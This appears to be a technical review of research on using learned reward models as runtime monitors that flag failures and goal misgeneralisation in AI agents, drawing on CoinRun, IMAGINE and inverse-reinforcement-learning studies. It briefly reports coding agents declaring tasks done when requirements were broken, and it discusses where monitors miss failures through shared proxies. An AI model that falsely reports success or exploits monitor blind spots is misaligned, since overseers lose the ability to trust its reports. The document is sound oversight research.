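# Learned reward models as runtime monitors for policy failure and goal misgeneralisation

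## What a reward model can tell us about a running agent

A reward model is a learned function that scores how well a situation, or a whole episode of behaviour, fulfils an intended task. Developers mostly use reward models to train AI agents, by scoring the results of what an agent tries and reinforcing the behaviour that scores well. The scores may also be useful after training, because an agent working in a kitchen or a code repository will meet situations that its training did not cover and will fail in some of them. If the reward model still scores failures lower than successes in those situations, a low score could alert a human operator even when the agent's behaviour looks normal.

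*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) mentions in passing that reward models could detect robot failures if a threshold were set on their predicted rewards, but adds that one such model needed extra training before its estimates became reliable. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose robot reward models among existing runtime monitors, which are systems that watch a deployed agent and raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold.

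### Policy, reward function, reward model and critic

Suppose a robot arm has the task of putting a red cup on a shelf. Its policy is the learned rule that turns its observations, here camera images, into its next movement. The policy may be learned through reinforcement learning, in which the arm tries many movements and training strengthens those that lead to reward, or by imitating human demonstrations. The reward function assigns 1 if the cup is on the shelf and 0 if it is not. In a simulator, a line of code can check the cup's coordinates. A reward model is useful in a real kitchen, where no such check is available. It learns from examples that people have labelled, such as pairs of attempts with the better one marked, and then estimates the reward from the images alone.

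*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes using a reward model as a way to separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. One benefit it lists is that developers can check separately whether the reward model and the policy match the user's intentions. Runtime monitoring depends on it being possible for one to match and the other not to.

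Many reinforcement learning methods also train a critic, which is easy to mistake for a reward model. A critic estimates the reward that the policy will still collect from the present state s:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. When the arm holds the cup firmly, halfway to the shelf, a reward model that scores task completion should return 0, because the cup is not on the shelf. The critic, which predicts future reward, might return 0.9, because this policy nearly always succeeds from there. The correct value would be lower for a clumsier policy in the same position, but the correct reward would still be 0. Once the cup is on the shelf and the episode has ended, the reward model should return 1, and there is no future reward for the critic to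 predict.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. The agent sees only the screen's pixels. It starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) put the coin at the right end of every training level, next to a wall. After 200 million training steps across 100,000 levels, the agent reached the end competently. They then placed the coin at random accessible spots in the test levels. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally running past the coin on the way.

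In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned exactly the same reward, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured either goal. The agent still picked up the coin somewhat more often than it would have by accident if the coin had been invisible. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents pursued the coin far more reliably in the test levels.

The game also shows why a critic is a poor substitute for a reward model. With Langosco and colleagues' discount (γ = 0.999), an accurate critic would assign a value of about 9 to a state from which the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, although the agent has achieved nothing yet. Their critic learned from the same levels as the policy and shared an image-processing network with it. It gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there.

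### Kinds of failure

Moving the coin is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent saw in training and those it meets in deployment. Under such a shift, an agent may have a capability failure, where it acts incompetently. A CoinRun agent that fails this way dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but pursues a proxy goal instead of the one it was trained on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalises a proxy goal as one that calls for similar behaviour to the intended goal in the training environment but not in new ones.

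In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which a partner bot demonstrated during training. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and repeatedly incurred penalties, even though it could observe them. It scored much lower than an agent that stood still or moved at random, which would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1.

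An agent with a wrong goal may still behave consistently in unfamiliar surroundings, so an operator cannot count on erratic behaviour to reveal the problem. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 agents that had learned to reach particular objects in mazes. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, for 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They then gave every object one score per agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. The predictions matched the more frequent choice in about 90% of cases, although nothing in training had required such consistent preferences.

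A low score from a reward model shows only that something went wrong. If the agent is also behaving competently, that suggests goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues test for competence formally by checking whether a goal explains the agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions does.

Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly specified reward. If the designers of CoinRun had carelessly rewarded the agent for touching the right-hand wall, an agent that ran past the coin would receive full reward, and the fault would lie in the reward function. CoinRun actually rewards reaching the coin, so the agent that runs past it scores poorly on the reward it was trained on, as Langosco and colleagues point out. In principle, this helps with monitoring, because the correct reward function would reveal the failure at once if anyone could compute it during deployment. A reward model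 is an attempt to estimate the correct reward where no one can compute it directly.

A silent failure produces no error signal and no visible hesitation in the policy. Agents with the wrong goal tend to fail this way, but so do agents that simply lack a skill. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, asked language-model agents to write code for mechanical parts and measured the results exactly. Agents declared the part finished in 98% of 156 single attempts. In 14.1% of attempts, the agent declared success on a valid-looking part that broke at least one requirement. This share fell to 3.2% when agents had to see measurements of the final part before declaring it done.

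Repeating a task does not necessarily expose an agent's failures. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran coding agents five times on each of 50 software bugs. On 19 of the bugs, GPT-5 submitted a fix every time and every fix failed. Its five wrong fixes for a bug tended to resemble one another, so a monitor that looks for inconsistency would have flagged few of these failures. Agia and colleagues found the same limit in robots. Their first detector compares successive plans for the same stretch of movement. It catches a robot that keeps changing course but misses one that steadily puts an object in the wrong place. They added a second detector, a vision-language model (a system that takes images and text together), which is given the task and checks video of the robot for progress. Together, the two detectors found 18% more failures than either did alone.

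### A monitor, step by step

A monitor built on a reward model records the episode so far, as camera images or the game screen, and does not need access to the policy's internals. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) contrasts such external monitors, which work across policies, with monitors that use a policy's internal features and need refitting for each new policy.

Next, the reward model scores the record against the intended task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives separate scores for how well the agent carried out the steps and whether the user's goal was achieved. A CoinRun agent that jumps every obstacle but misses the coin would score high on execution, so a monitor that rewards skilful movement would not flag the failure.

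Scoring a run is simple at the end of an episode but harder in the middle, because even successful runs start with the task undone. Bhardwaj and colleagues handle this by comparing a run's estimated progress with the average progress of successful runs at the same point. They estimate progress from the policy's internal activity, but the comparison works just as well with a separate reward model's progress score, which is a running estimate from 0 to 1 of how far the task has advanced. If successful runs take 200 steps, a run should be about halfway done at step 100, so a progress score of 0.2 at that point means a lag of 0.3.

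The monitor then compares the score, or the lag, with a threshold. Developers commonly set the threshold from successful runs, since failures are varied and hard to collect in advance. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and sets the threshold at the highest warning score any of them reached. A new successful run under the same conditions has a one-in-twenty chance of scoring highest of the twenty, so the expected false alarm rate is at most 5%. That limit is not guaranteed after a distribution shift, which is when an operator most needs the monitor. Some monitors, such as the one in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), also require the score to stay above the threshold for several frames, so that one noisy image does not set off an alarm.

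If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the agent or calls a human.

### Measuring a monitor

In this field a "positive" is a failure. The true positive rate is the share of failed episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of successful episodes in which it does so. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left unflagged:

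balanced accuracy = ½ × (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate)

*OGAM* (2026) reports counts that can serve as a worked example. Its monitor tracks a robot policy's attention to objects and is not a reward model, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Each policy was run 130 times on rephrased versions of instructions that every policy had carried out perfectly in their original wording.

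| | OpenVLA policy | UniVLA policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 58 of 67 (87%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Successes flagged | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 90.9% | 96.6% |
| Plain accuracy of a monitor that never raises an alarm | 48% | 81% |

The last row shows why researchers use balanced accuracy. UniVLA succeeds so often that a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on 81% of its episodes, but the monitor's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports balanced figures throughout for this reason.

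Detection delay is the time from the start of the failure to the first alarm. Someone has to decide when the failure started, which is not always obvious. For example, a CoinRun agent that has just jumped over the coin could still turn back. The surgical study used the average of the start times that three people marked on video. Other work measures alarm time from the start of the episode instead, with a median of 10.3 seconds for OpenVLA.

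Bhardwaj and colleagues average detection time over detected failures only, which makes a monitor look better than it is if it catches the easy cases quickly and misses the rest. *ReAP* (2026) avoids this by expressing alarm time as a fraction of the episode and counting each missed failure as 1. A reward model may also be accurate but late to detect a failure. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, RoboReward sorts completed attempts well but does worst at detecting when an attempt goes backwards.

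### The two conditions

For a reward model to work as a monitor, it must judge new situations more reliably than the policy acts in them. If a policy fails in 5 episodes out of 100 and the reward model misjudges one episode in five at random, the monitor catches 4 of the 5 failures but also raises 19 false alarms. An operator will probably stop responding to the alarms when only 4 in 23 are real.

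The reward model's errors must also fall on different episodes from the policy's. Suppose the policy fails in 20 episodes out of 100 and the reward model misjudges only 10. If those 10 errors are spread evenly, 2 land on failures and 8 on successes, and the monitor catches 18 of the 20 failures. If all 10 land on failures, it catches half. An operator needs to know how often the reward model errs when the policy has failed, and can't work this out from overall accuracy, which is 90% in both cases. The worst case is shared misgeneralisation, in which the policy and the reward model have learned the same proxy and every failure gets a high score.

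There are good reasons to hope for the first condition. To score CoinRun, a reward model has to recognise contact with the coin but doesn't need to know when to jump. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze. A reward model can learn from a few example routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, marked as better than anything else, whereas a policy needs data that determine which way to turn at every cell. Many problems in computer science are similar. For example, it is hard to find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start, but easy to check a proposed route. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), language models learned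 to check such routes accurately without being able to produce them.

But a reward model that is easier to learn than a policy is not necessarily more robust under distribution shift, and on some tasks it is no easier to learn. Leike and colleagues give the example of yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare "yes" takes as much knowledge as answering. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that reward models generalise better as a rule, and ask why two models with the same starting point and training data should differ in new situations. In experiments on summarising text, they compared ordinary reward models with ones built from a policy's word-by-word probabilities. The ordinary models were better at picking good summaries from unfamiliar samples, but they were also better on familiar ones, so the result may reflect an easier learning problem more than greater robustness to novelty.

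The second condition is harder to meet, and simplicity can work against it. "The agent touched the right-hand wall" is about as simple as "the agent touched the coin", and both describe success equally well in the original CoinRun training levels. Training on those levels alone gives a reward model no more evidence than the policy had that the coin is the goal. Adding more judges may not help either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that a committee averages away its members' individual mistakes but not mistakes they all make, such as responding to the same misleading feature. Mehta found some overlap of this kind among agents. All four models failed on 8 of the 50 bugs in every run, although another 16 bugs produced consistent wrong fixes from only one model.

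The most direct way to keep a reward model from sharing the policy's errors is to train it on different data. It can learn from attempts by other agents and from labelled pictures, including pictures of situations the policy has never reached. Swamy and colleagues accept that this helps in cases like the maze, though for summarising text they saw no sign that reward models gained more from varied data than policies did. In CoinRun, images of the agent at the right-hand wall with the coin left behind, labelled "failed", would give a reward model the distinction between reaching the wall and collecting the coin, which was missing from the policy's training.

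## How the IMAGINE agent judged new goals and how it pursued them

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity Driven Exploration*, built a simulated agent called IMAGINE that learned a reward function alongside a policy. Other researchers have reused learned rewards in new settings, but this study tested both the reward function and the policy on the same goals, which the agent had never met in training. *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, a companion paper by Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020), describes the two abilities as knowing when a goal is achieved (the reward function) and knowing how to achieve it (the policy).

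The reward function and the policy learned from the same episodes, so IMAGINE lacked the safeguard of a reward model trained on different data. Where the two handled a new goal differently, the likely reasons are that their inputs took different forms and that judging whether a goal has been met is a different task from pursuing it.

### The Playground world

Playground is a flat, square world. The agent can move in any direction and open or close a gripper. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies (food and water). Every object is some shade of red, green or blue, and the agent can pick up any of them. An animal grows if the agent brings it food or water. A plant grows only with water, and furniture never grows.

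The agent receives a list of numbers rather than images. The list gives the agent's position and the state of its gripper. For each object, it gives the type, position, colour and size, and whether the agent is holding it. The list also records how much each of these values has changed since the start of the episode. It has no entry for categories such as "animal", so the agent has to learn from language which objects belong together.

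Goals are short sentences such as "go top left", "grasp red cat" or "grow blue lion", and 256 of them are achievable. The agent starts with none of these goals. At the end of each episode, a program simulating a human companion lists what is true of the final scene, and the agent adds those descriptions to its goals. The researchers reserved 64 goals for testing, and the program never lists them.

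### A reward function that answers yes or no

IMAGINE's reward function is a classifier that takes a state and a goal and returns 1 if the state fulfils the goal and 0 otherwise. Its training examples come from the companion's descriptions. If an episode ends with the agent holding a red cat, the companion reports "grasp red cat" and "grasp any red thing", among others, and the final state paired with each of these becomes a positive example. The same state paired with any other goal the agent knows becomes a negative example, because the companion reports every true description it can give.

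The reward function checks the objects one at a time, and the scene fulfils the goal if at least one object does:

R(s, g) = OR(p₁, p₂, …, p_N), where pᵢ = NN(sᵢ ⊙ α(g))

Here sᵢ holds the numbers that describe object i and the agent's own body. The goal sentence determines α(g), a list of weights between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each number in sᵢ by its weight, so a weight near 0 removes a feature. NN is a small neural network, shared by all objects, that returns the probability pᵢ that object i fulfils the goal. The OR step returns 1 if any of these probabilities exceeds 0.5. If the goal is "grow blue dog" and the three objects score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the OR step returns 1.

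The policy also weights each object's features according to the goal, but it combines the objects by converting each one's weighted features into an intermediate list of numbers and adding up the lists. It computes the agent's next movement from the total. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, using rewards from the reward function.

The two designs should react differently to crowded scenes. Karch and colleagues trained the policy with three objects and tested it with up to ten. Its success on familiar goals held up reasonably well, but its success on new goals dropped quickly. They argue that a perfect OR step would be unaffected, because one more irrelevant object does not change whether some object fulfils the goal. With a real classifier, though, every extra object adds a chance of false credit, a positive verdict on an episode that did not fulfil the goal. If each object had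 an independent 1% chance of drawing false credit, the chance for the whole scene would be about 3% with three objects and almost 10% with ten.

A policy in Playground could also succeed by pursuing a proxy goal. Few scenes contain two red objects, so an agent told to grasp a red tree could often succeed by looking for anything red. Colas and colleagues checked for this on training goals by adding decoys, such as a red cat and a green tree alongside the red tree. The agent succeeded 98.1% of the time with decoys and 97.5% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

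### Five kinds of new goal

The 64 test goals fall into five groups, which differ in what the agent would have to carry over from training. The results in the table are zero-shot, meaning that neither the reward function nor the policy was trained on these goals. The researchers plotted each group's results as curves over training, and the table gives their verbal assessments of those curves.

| New goals | Number | What training had covered | Reward function (F1) | Policy (success rate) |
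|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour pairings, such as "grasp red tree" | 4 | Other red things and trees of other colours | Good, but seemingly below the policy | Good |
| Flowers, such as "grasp red flower" | 8 | The colours, but never the word "flower" | Poor | Fails |
| Grasping by category, such as "grasp any animal" | 4 | Growing animals, and grasping other things | Good | Good |
| Grasping a fly | 4 | Growing flies, and grasping other things | Good, but seemingly below the policy | Good |
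| Growing plants, such as "grow red cactus" | 44 | Growing animals, and grasping plants | Good | Weaker |

Plants are the only group of goals where the reward function did well and the policy struggled, so these results don't support a general rule that judging transfers better than acting. Twelve of the goals recombine familiar words without changing how the world works, and the policy needed no help with those. Karch and colleagues thought the reward function looked worse than the policy overall, especially on the colour pairings and the fly.

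The two columns also measure different things. The policy's success rate is the share of episodes in which it achieves the goal. F1 combines two properties of the reward function's positive verdicts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of credited states that really fulfil the goal, and recall is the share of goal-fulfilling states that receive credit. The "positive" here is a success, whereas for a monitor it is a failure. Because F1 ignores the failures that the reward function correctly rejects, it can be a misleading guide to how well an alarm would work. Here are two imaginary sets of 100 states with the same F1:

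| | 20 states fulfil the goal | 80 states fulfil the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Successes credited | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| Failures credited | 4 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| F1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Failures an alarm would flag | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Balanced accuracy of the alarm | 87.5% | 50% |

In the second set, an alarm would do no better than guessing. A good F1 on IMAGINE's new goals is therefore not enough to determine how many failures an alarm would have caught.

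Colas and colleagues calculated these F1 scores on episodes from a different trained policy, using the same episodes for every run. They warn that the scores may not reflect how well the reward function generalised while it was learning alongside its own policy. This matters for monitoring because a monitor has to judge the mistakes of the policy it watches. If the other policy rarely brings food to plants, for example, its episodes are a poor test of whether the reward function would recognise that mistake.

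### Why the plant goals separated judge from actor

In training, the agent learned to grow animals by carrying food or water to them. Either supply worked, so training did not favour one over the other. Plants grow only with water, but when the researchers asked the agent to grow one with both supplies in the scene, it brought food and water equally often. A video on the project page of Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) shows the agent taking food to a plant and the plant failing to grow. A policy that chooses evenly will fail about half the time, and its movements will look just as purposeful when it fails.

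The reward function can distinguish these attempts without any information about food or water, because its input includes the change in each object's size since the start of the episode. Whenever the agent grew an animal in training, the animal got bigger, and the same test works for a cactus. The cactus grows if the agent brings water but stays the same size if it brings food, so a reward function that relies on the change in size rewards only the attempt with water. The policy, however, has to account for what causes growth, which differs between animals and plants.

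Colas and colleagues found some direct evidence of this when they examined the weights that one trained agent applied to its inputs. For "grow" goals, the reward function put most of its weight on the change in the object's size. The policy also gave high weight to the object's position, which it needed to reach the object.

The design probably also kept the reward function from using "a supply has reached the target" as a proxy for "the target has grown", even though the two went together for animals. NN receives only one object at a time, along with the agent's body, so it cannot compare the position of the water with that of the cactus. The closest proxy it could learn would be something like "the agent is next to the target with its gripper closed". The policy, however, adds up information from all the objects and can relate a supply to its target. A reward function with access to the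 whole scene might have learned the same shortcut as the policy and counted bringing food as success.

This advantage came from the researchers' choice to supply size and change in size as numerical features. A reward model given only a single camera image from the end of the episode could not distinguish a large cactus that had grown from one that had been large from the start.

### Retraining on imagined goals

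Colas and colleagues used the reward function to improve the policy. They let the agent invent goals by swapping words that had appeared in the same position in known sentences. If it knew both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treated "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable and could turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". This generated 136 new goals, of which 56 were achievable. Those 56 were all the test goals except the eight about flowers, which the agent could not invent because it had never encountered the word "flower".

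The agent then practised the invented goals. The companion never described a plant growing, so the only reward came from the agent's own reward function. Over time the policy learned to favour water over food for plants. Agents that practised invented goals averaged a success rate of 0.76 on the test goals, compared with 0.51 for agents that did not.

Most of this gain must have come from the plant goals, which make up 44 of the 64 test goals. The researchers say these were the only group with room to improve. If success on the other 20 goals stayed the same, success on the plant goals rose by about 0.36 (0.25 × 64 ÷ 44).

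The researchers also ran control experiments in which agents practised goals made of random words, or of random numbers in place of encoded sentences. None of these agents did significantly better than agents that invented no goals. The benefit of inventing goals therefore seems to come from judging meaningful goals rather than from practising more varied ones.

The shift towards water shows that the reward function rewarded water more than food on average, but another result suggests that many of its individual verdicts were unreliable. When the researchers trained the reward function separately on 50,000 recorded episodes, its F1 was nearly perfect on training goals but averaged only 0.64 on test goals. Flowers can't account for all of that error, because a score of 0 on all eight flower goals and 1 on the other 56 would still have averaged 0.875. Karch and colleagues trained a variant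 that examines objects in pairs, using only grasping goals, and it scored 0.94 on eleven test goals from the colour, animal and fly groups. Much of the remaining error was therefore probably on plants, although the variant's training was too different for a firm conclusion.

A policy can learn from a fairly inaccurate reward function. Suppose the reward function rewarded 70% of the attempts with water and 20% of those with food. Over thousands of episodes, the policy would still learn to prefer water. An alarm with the same error rates would miss 20% of the failures and flag 30% of the successes.

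### Flowers and the shared language encoder

The flower goals are a different kind of test because they contain a word the agent has never encountered. "Grasp red flower" requires a familiar action on an object the agent can handle like any other. The policy failed on these goals, and the reward function was poor at judging whether they had been achieved.

The reward function and the policy both calculate their weights from the output of the same language encoder, a network that takes in the goal one word at a time and converts it into 100 numbers. The encoder is trained together with the reward function, and the policy uses its output. Colas and colleagues attribute the failure on flowers to the encoder, because an unfamiliar word disturbs the encoding of the whole sentence, which can affect even the familiar words "grasp" and "red".

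The examined weights suggest how an unfamiliar goal word could mislead the reward function. When a goal named a type of object, such as a dog, the reward function suppressed the input entry for that type and kept the entries for the others. A dog then left the remaining entries empty, which indicated a match, while a cat left a number in them, which indicated a mismatch. The agent had learned in training which entry to suppress for "dog" but not for "flower", so the reward function might have rejected real flowers, accepted some other object, or behaved unpredictably from one goal to the next.

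A monitor could catch some of these errors more easily than others. If the encoder gave "grasp red flower" nearly the same numbers as "grasp red rose", the policy would pick up a rose and the reward function would count this as success. Both mistakes would come from the same encoding error. This is a form of shared misgeneralisation, though it comes from a missing word, whereas in CoinRun it comes from ambiguous training levels.

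It is less clear how much the shared encoder contributed to the error. The word "flower" was missing from all the training data, so two separate encoders would probably both have misrepresented it as well. But they would have started from different random settings and might have made different errors, with one representing it as a rose and the other as a cactus. The reward function would then be less likely to reward the policy's mistake. Even with a shared encoder, the policy and the reward function can disagree, because they calculate their weights separately. Colas and colleagues did not test an agent with two encoders, so their results can't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of the missing word.

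Giving the reward function an encoder trained on more text would be a more promising remedy than giving it a second encoder, because the extra text would provide evidence about the word "flower" that the policy lacked.

### What an alarm would do on these goals

Colas and colleagues used the reward function only for training. They never ran it as an alarm, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well it would work as one.

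Such an alarm would be simple to build. At the end of each episode, the monitor would give the reward function the original goal and the final state, and alert an operator if the function returned 0. The monitor could not judge attempts midway, because a cactus is still its original size while the agent is fetching water. The developer could also adjust the 0.5 threshold in the OR step. Raising it would catch more failures but also flag more successes by mistake.

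In 100 attempts to grow a plant, with both supplies present and a policy that has not practised on plants, about 50 would fail because the agent brings food. With the invented error rates used above, the alarm would flag 40 of those failures and 15 successes, so almost three-quarters of its alerts would be real. An operator could use this alarm, and might soon notice that nearly every real alert involved food.

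The alert would not show what kind of failure had occurred. The agent competently carries food to the cactus, so it could be pursuing the proxy goal "bring it a supply", which coincided with making the target grow as long as every target was an animal. But the agent might equally be trying to make the cactus grow without knowing that food won't work, which would be a capability failure. The reward function returns 0 in both cases. It should also return 0 when the task is impossible, as it was when the agent set itself the goal of growing furniture. The agent brought food or water to the furniture in 35% of those attempts.

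Retraining the policy would make the same alarm less useful. If only 5 of 100 attempts then failed, the alarm would catch 4 of them and flag about 28 successes. The remaining failures might also be harder to catch, because the policy would have learned to repeat any mistakes that the reward function wrongly approved. A developer who wants reward models for both training and monitoring would do well to keep a separate one just for monitoring.

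The alarm would be unreliable on the flower goals, because it could go off when the agent correctly grasped a red flower and stay silent when it grasped something else. A program that compared each new goal with the short list of words used in training would work better and take less computation. It would find, before the agent moved, that "flower" was not on the list.

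## Reusing learned rewards in new settings

IMAGINE's reward function clearly transferred better than its policy on only one of five groups of goals, but researchers have long expected learned rewards to transfer better in general. The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote an early paper in the field, calling the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a robot that puts a cup on a kitchen shelf needs different movements if someone moves the shelf, but its task is the same.

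*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) also addresses the problem that many different reward functions can make the same demonstrated policy optimal. A reward of 0 everywhere is one of them, because it makes every policy optimal. A learned reward may therefore fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be wrong about situations they don't cover.

### BC-IRL and the reaching task

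Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, show how this can happen. They trained rewards for a point that had to move to the centre of a flat area, using one demonstration from each of the four corners. The reward learned by AIRL, an established method, was high along the X that the demonstrations traced and low elsewhere, so a new policy that started between the arms of the X had almost nothing to guide it. BC-IRL's reward increased towards the centre from every direction.

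BC-IRL gets this result by judging a reward by its effect on a policy. The policy first practises and takes a small step towards whatever the current reward favours. The method then compares the updated policy's actions with the demonstrator's:

L(ψ) = average of (π_θ′(s) − a)², where θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ, ψ)

Here a is the demonstrator's action in state s, and π_θ′(s) is the updated policy's action in the same state. The policy's parameters are θ before the step and θ′ after it, ψ is the reward's parameters, J is the policy's expected total reward, and α is the step size. Because θ′ depends on ψ, the method can calculate how a different reward would have changed the step, and it adjusts ψ to bring the policy's actions closer to the demonstrator's. During practice, the policy reaches states that no demonstration contains, so the reward has to be useful there too.

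The main test used a simulated robot arm that had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 20 cm sides. The researchers then widened the range of start positions and targets to cubes of up to 55 cm, and in some tests left out the region used in training. They compared three kinds of transfer: running the old policy unchanged, training a new policy on the old reward, and continuing to train the old policy on the old reward. The table gives success rates in per cent.

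| Test region | BC-IRL: policy | BC-IRL: reward | BC-IRL: both | AIRL: policy | AIRL: reward | AIRL: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 94 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 96 | 92 |
| 40 cm | 70 | 100 | 100 | 57 | 94 | 81 |
| 55 cm | 48 | 76 | 80 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| 25 cm, without training region | 87 | 100 | 100 | 74 | 98 | 5 |
| 40 cm, without training region | 70 | 100 | 100 | 58 | 88 | 17 |
| 55 cm, without training region | 49 | 78 | 76 | 42 | 34 | 21 |

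BC-IRL's reward did better than its policy in all six tests. AIRL's reward did better than its policy in four, but slightly worse in the two widest regions. A shortage of demonstrations can't explain AIRL's weakness, because its reward did about as well in the 55 cm region with 5 demonstrations as with 100. The figures are uncertain, since each comes from only three training runs, and BC-IRL's 76% varied by about 16 percentage points between runs.

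New policies trained on AIRL's reward reached a 98% success rate in that region. Oddly, continuing to train the old policy on the same reward cut its success rate from 74% to 5%. How well a reward works for one policy may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on another.

The comparison also favours the reward because the new policies practised in the new setting and the old policy did not. IMAGINE's policy needed similar practice to learn to prefer water for plants. *Zero-shot Policy Learning with Spatial Temporal Reward Decomposition on Contingency-aware Observation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that played a new level of Super Mario Bros. without practising there. The agent learned from recorded play to score the area around Mario and to predict the effect of each action, then used both abilities to plan its way through the level. It averaged 1,359 points for progress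 in the training level and 790 in the new one, where it beat policies that had learned from better demonstrations or extra practice in the training level. Some of that advantage may have come from predicting the effects of actions rather than from the reward.

### Following instructions in unfamiliar houses

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) compared learned rewards and policies on household instructions such as "go to X" and "move X to Y", using 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. The agent saw its surroundings in four directions, with every object already labelled by type. They trained a reward on ten demonstrations of each training task, and a policy to copy the best possible actions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

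| | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Learned reward with exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Learned reward with trial and error | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

With exact planning, the reward kept 54% of its training success in new houses, while the policy kept 21%. The policy was much worse at tasks that required moving an object and completed none of them in new houses.

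Exact planning requires a full map of the house and the effects of every action. When the researchers instead trained an agent by trial and error with DQN, a standard method, the learned reward's advantage disappeared. The agent mostly struggled to find the goal. Even with a reward trained directly on the correct values, agents succeeded only 9.2% of the time in new houses. Adding hints computed from the map raised their success rate to 57.5%, but agents using the reward learned from demonstrations reached only 14.9% with the same help. Fu and colleagues suspect that small, meaningless variations in the learned reward distracted agents that had not yet found the goal.

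Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, adapted this method to images of real buildings and instructions written by people. In unfamiliar buildings it succeeded 21.6% of the time, compared with 30.0% for a policy trained to copy demonstrations. This is only indirect evidence about the reward, because they reused a policy already trained on it instead of training a new one in each building.

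Zhou and Small also found that, in one version of their method, the reward function learned to give high scores to computer-generated instructions whatever the agent did, because those instructions appeared only in examples of success. A monitor that learned this shortcut would miss the agent's failures on such instructions.

### Training well and detecting well

Most of these results depend on a reward's ability to produce a good new policy, whereas a monitor has to score episodes from an existing one. Suppose a reward model scores a cup-and-shelf task once, at the end of each episode, and its scores shift with the lighting:

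| | Cup on shelf | Cup not on shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen used to set the alarm | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Darker kitchen | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Brighter kitchen | 1.4 | 0.9 |

In every kitchen, putting the cup on the shelf earns 0.5 more reward than failing to, so a new policy can learn the task in any of them. But no single alarm threshold works in all three. An alarm that goes off below 0.7 works perfectly in the first kitchen, flags every episode in the darker one, and misses every failure in the brighter one.

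Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a case of this in a small grid world. An agent had to reach a goal block, which could be in either of two corners. They trained a reward model on the correct rewards from expert play, and it learned to return 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. This worked because the agent covered the block when it reached it. When they put blocks in both corners, one block was still visible after the agent reached the other, so the model returned about 0 for a success. But it gave slightly negative scores elsewhere, and new policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. An alarm triggered by scores below 0.5 would have flagged every success. When they removed the block, the model returned about 1, so the same alarm would have stayed silent even though the agent had reached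 nothing.

Fu and colleagues' reward model often mistakenly rewarded the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down. A new policy could still learn the whole task if putting the object down earned more reward, but a monitor using this model might approve a robot that never put the object down.

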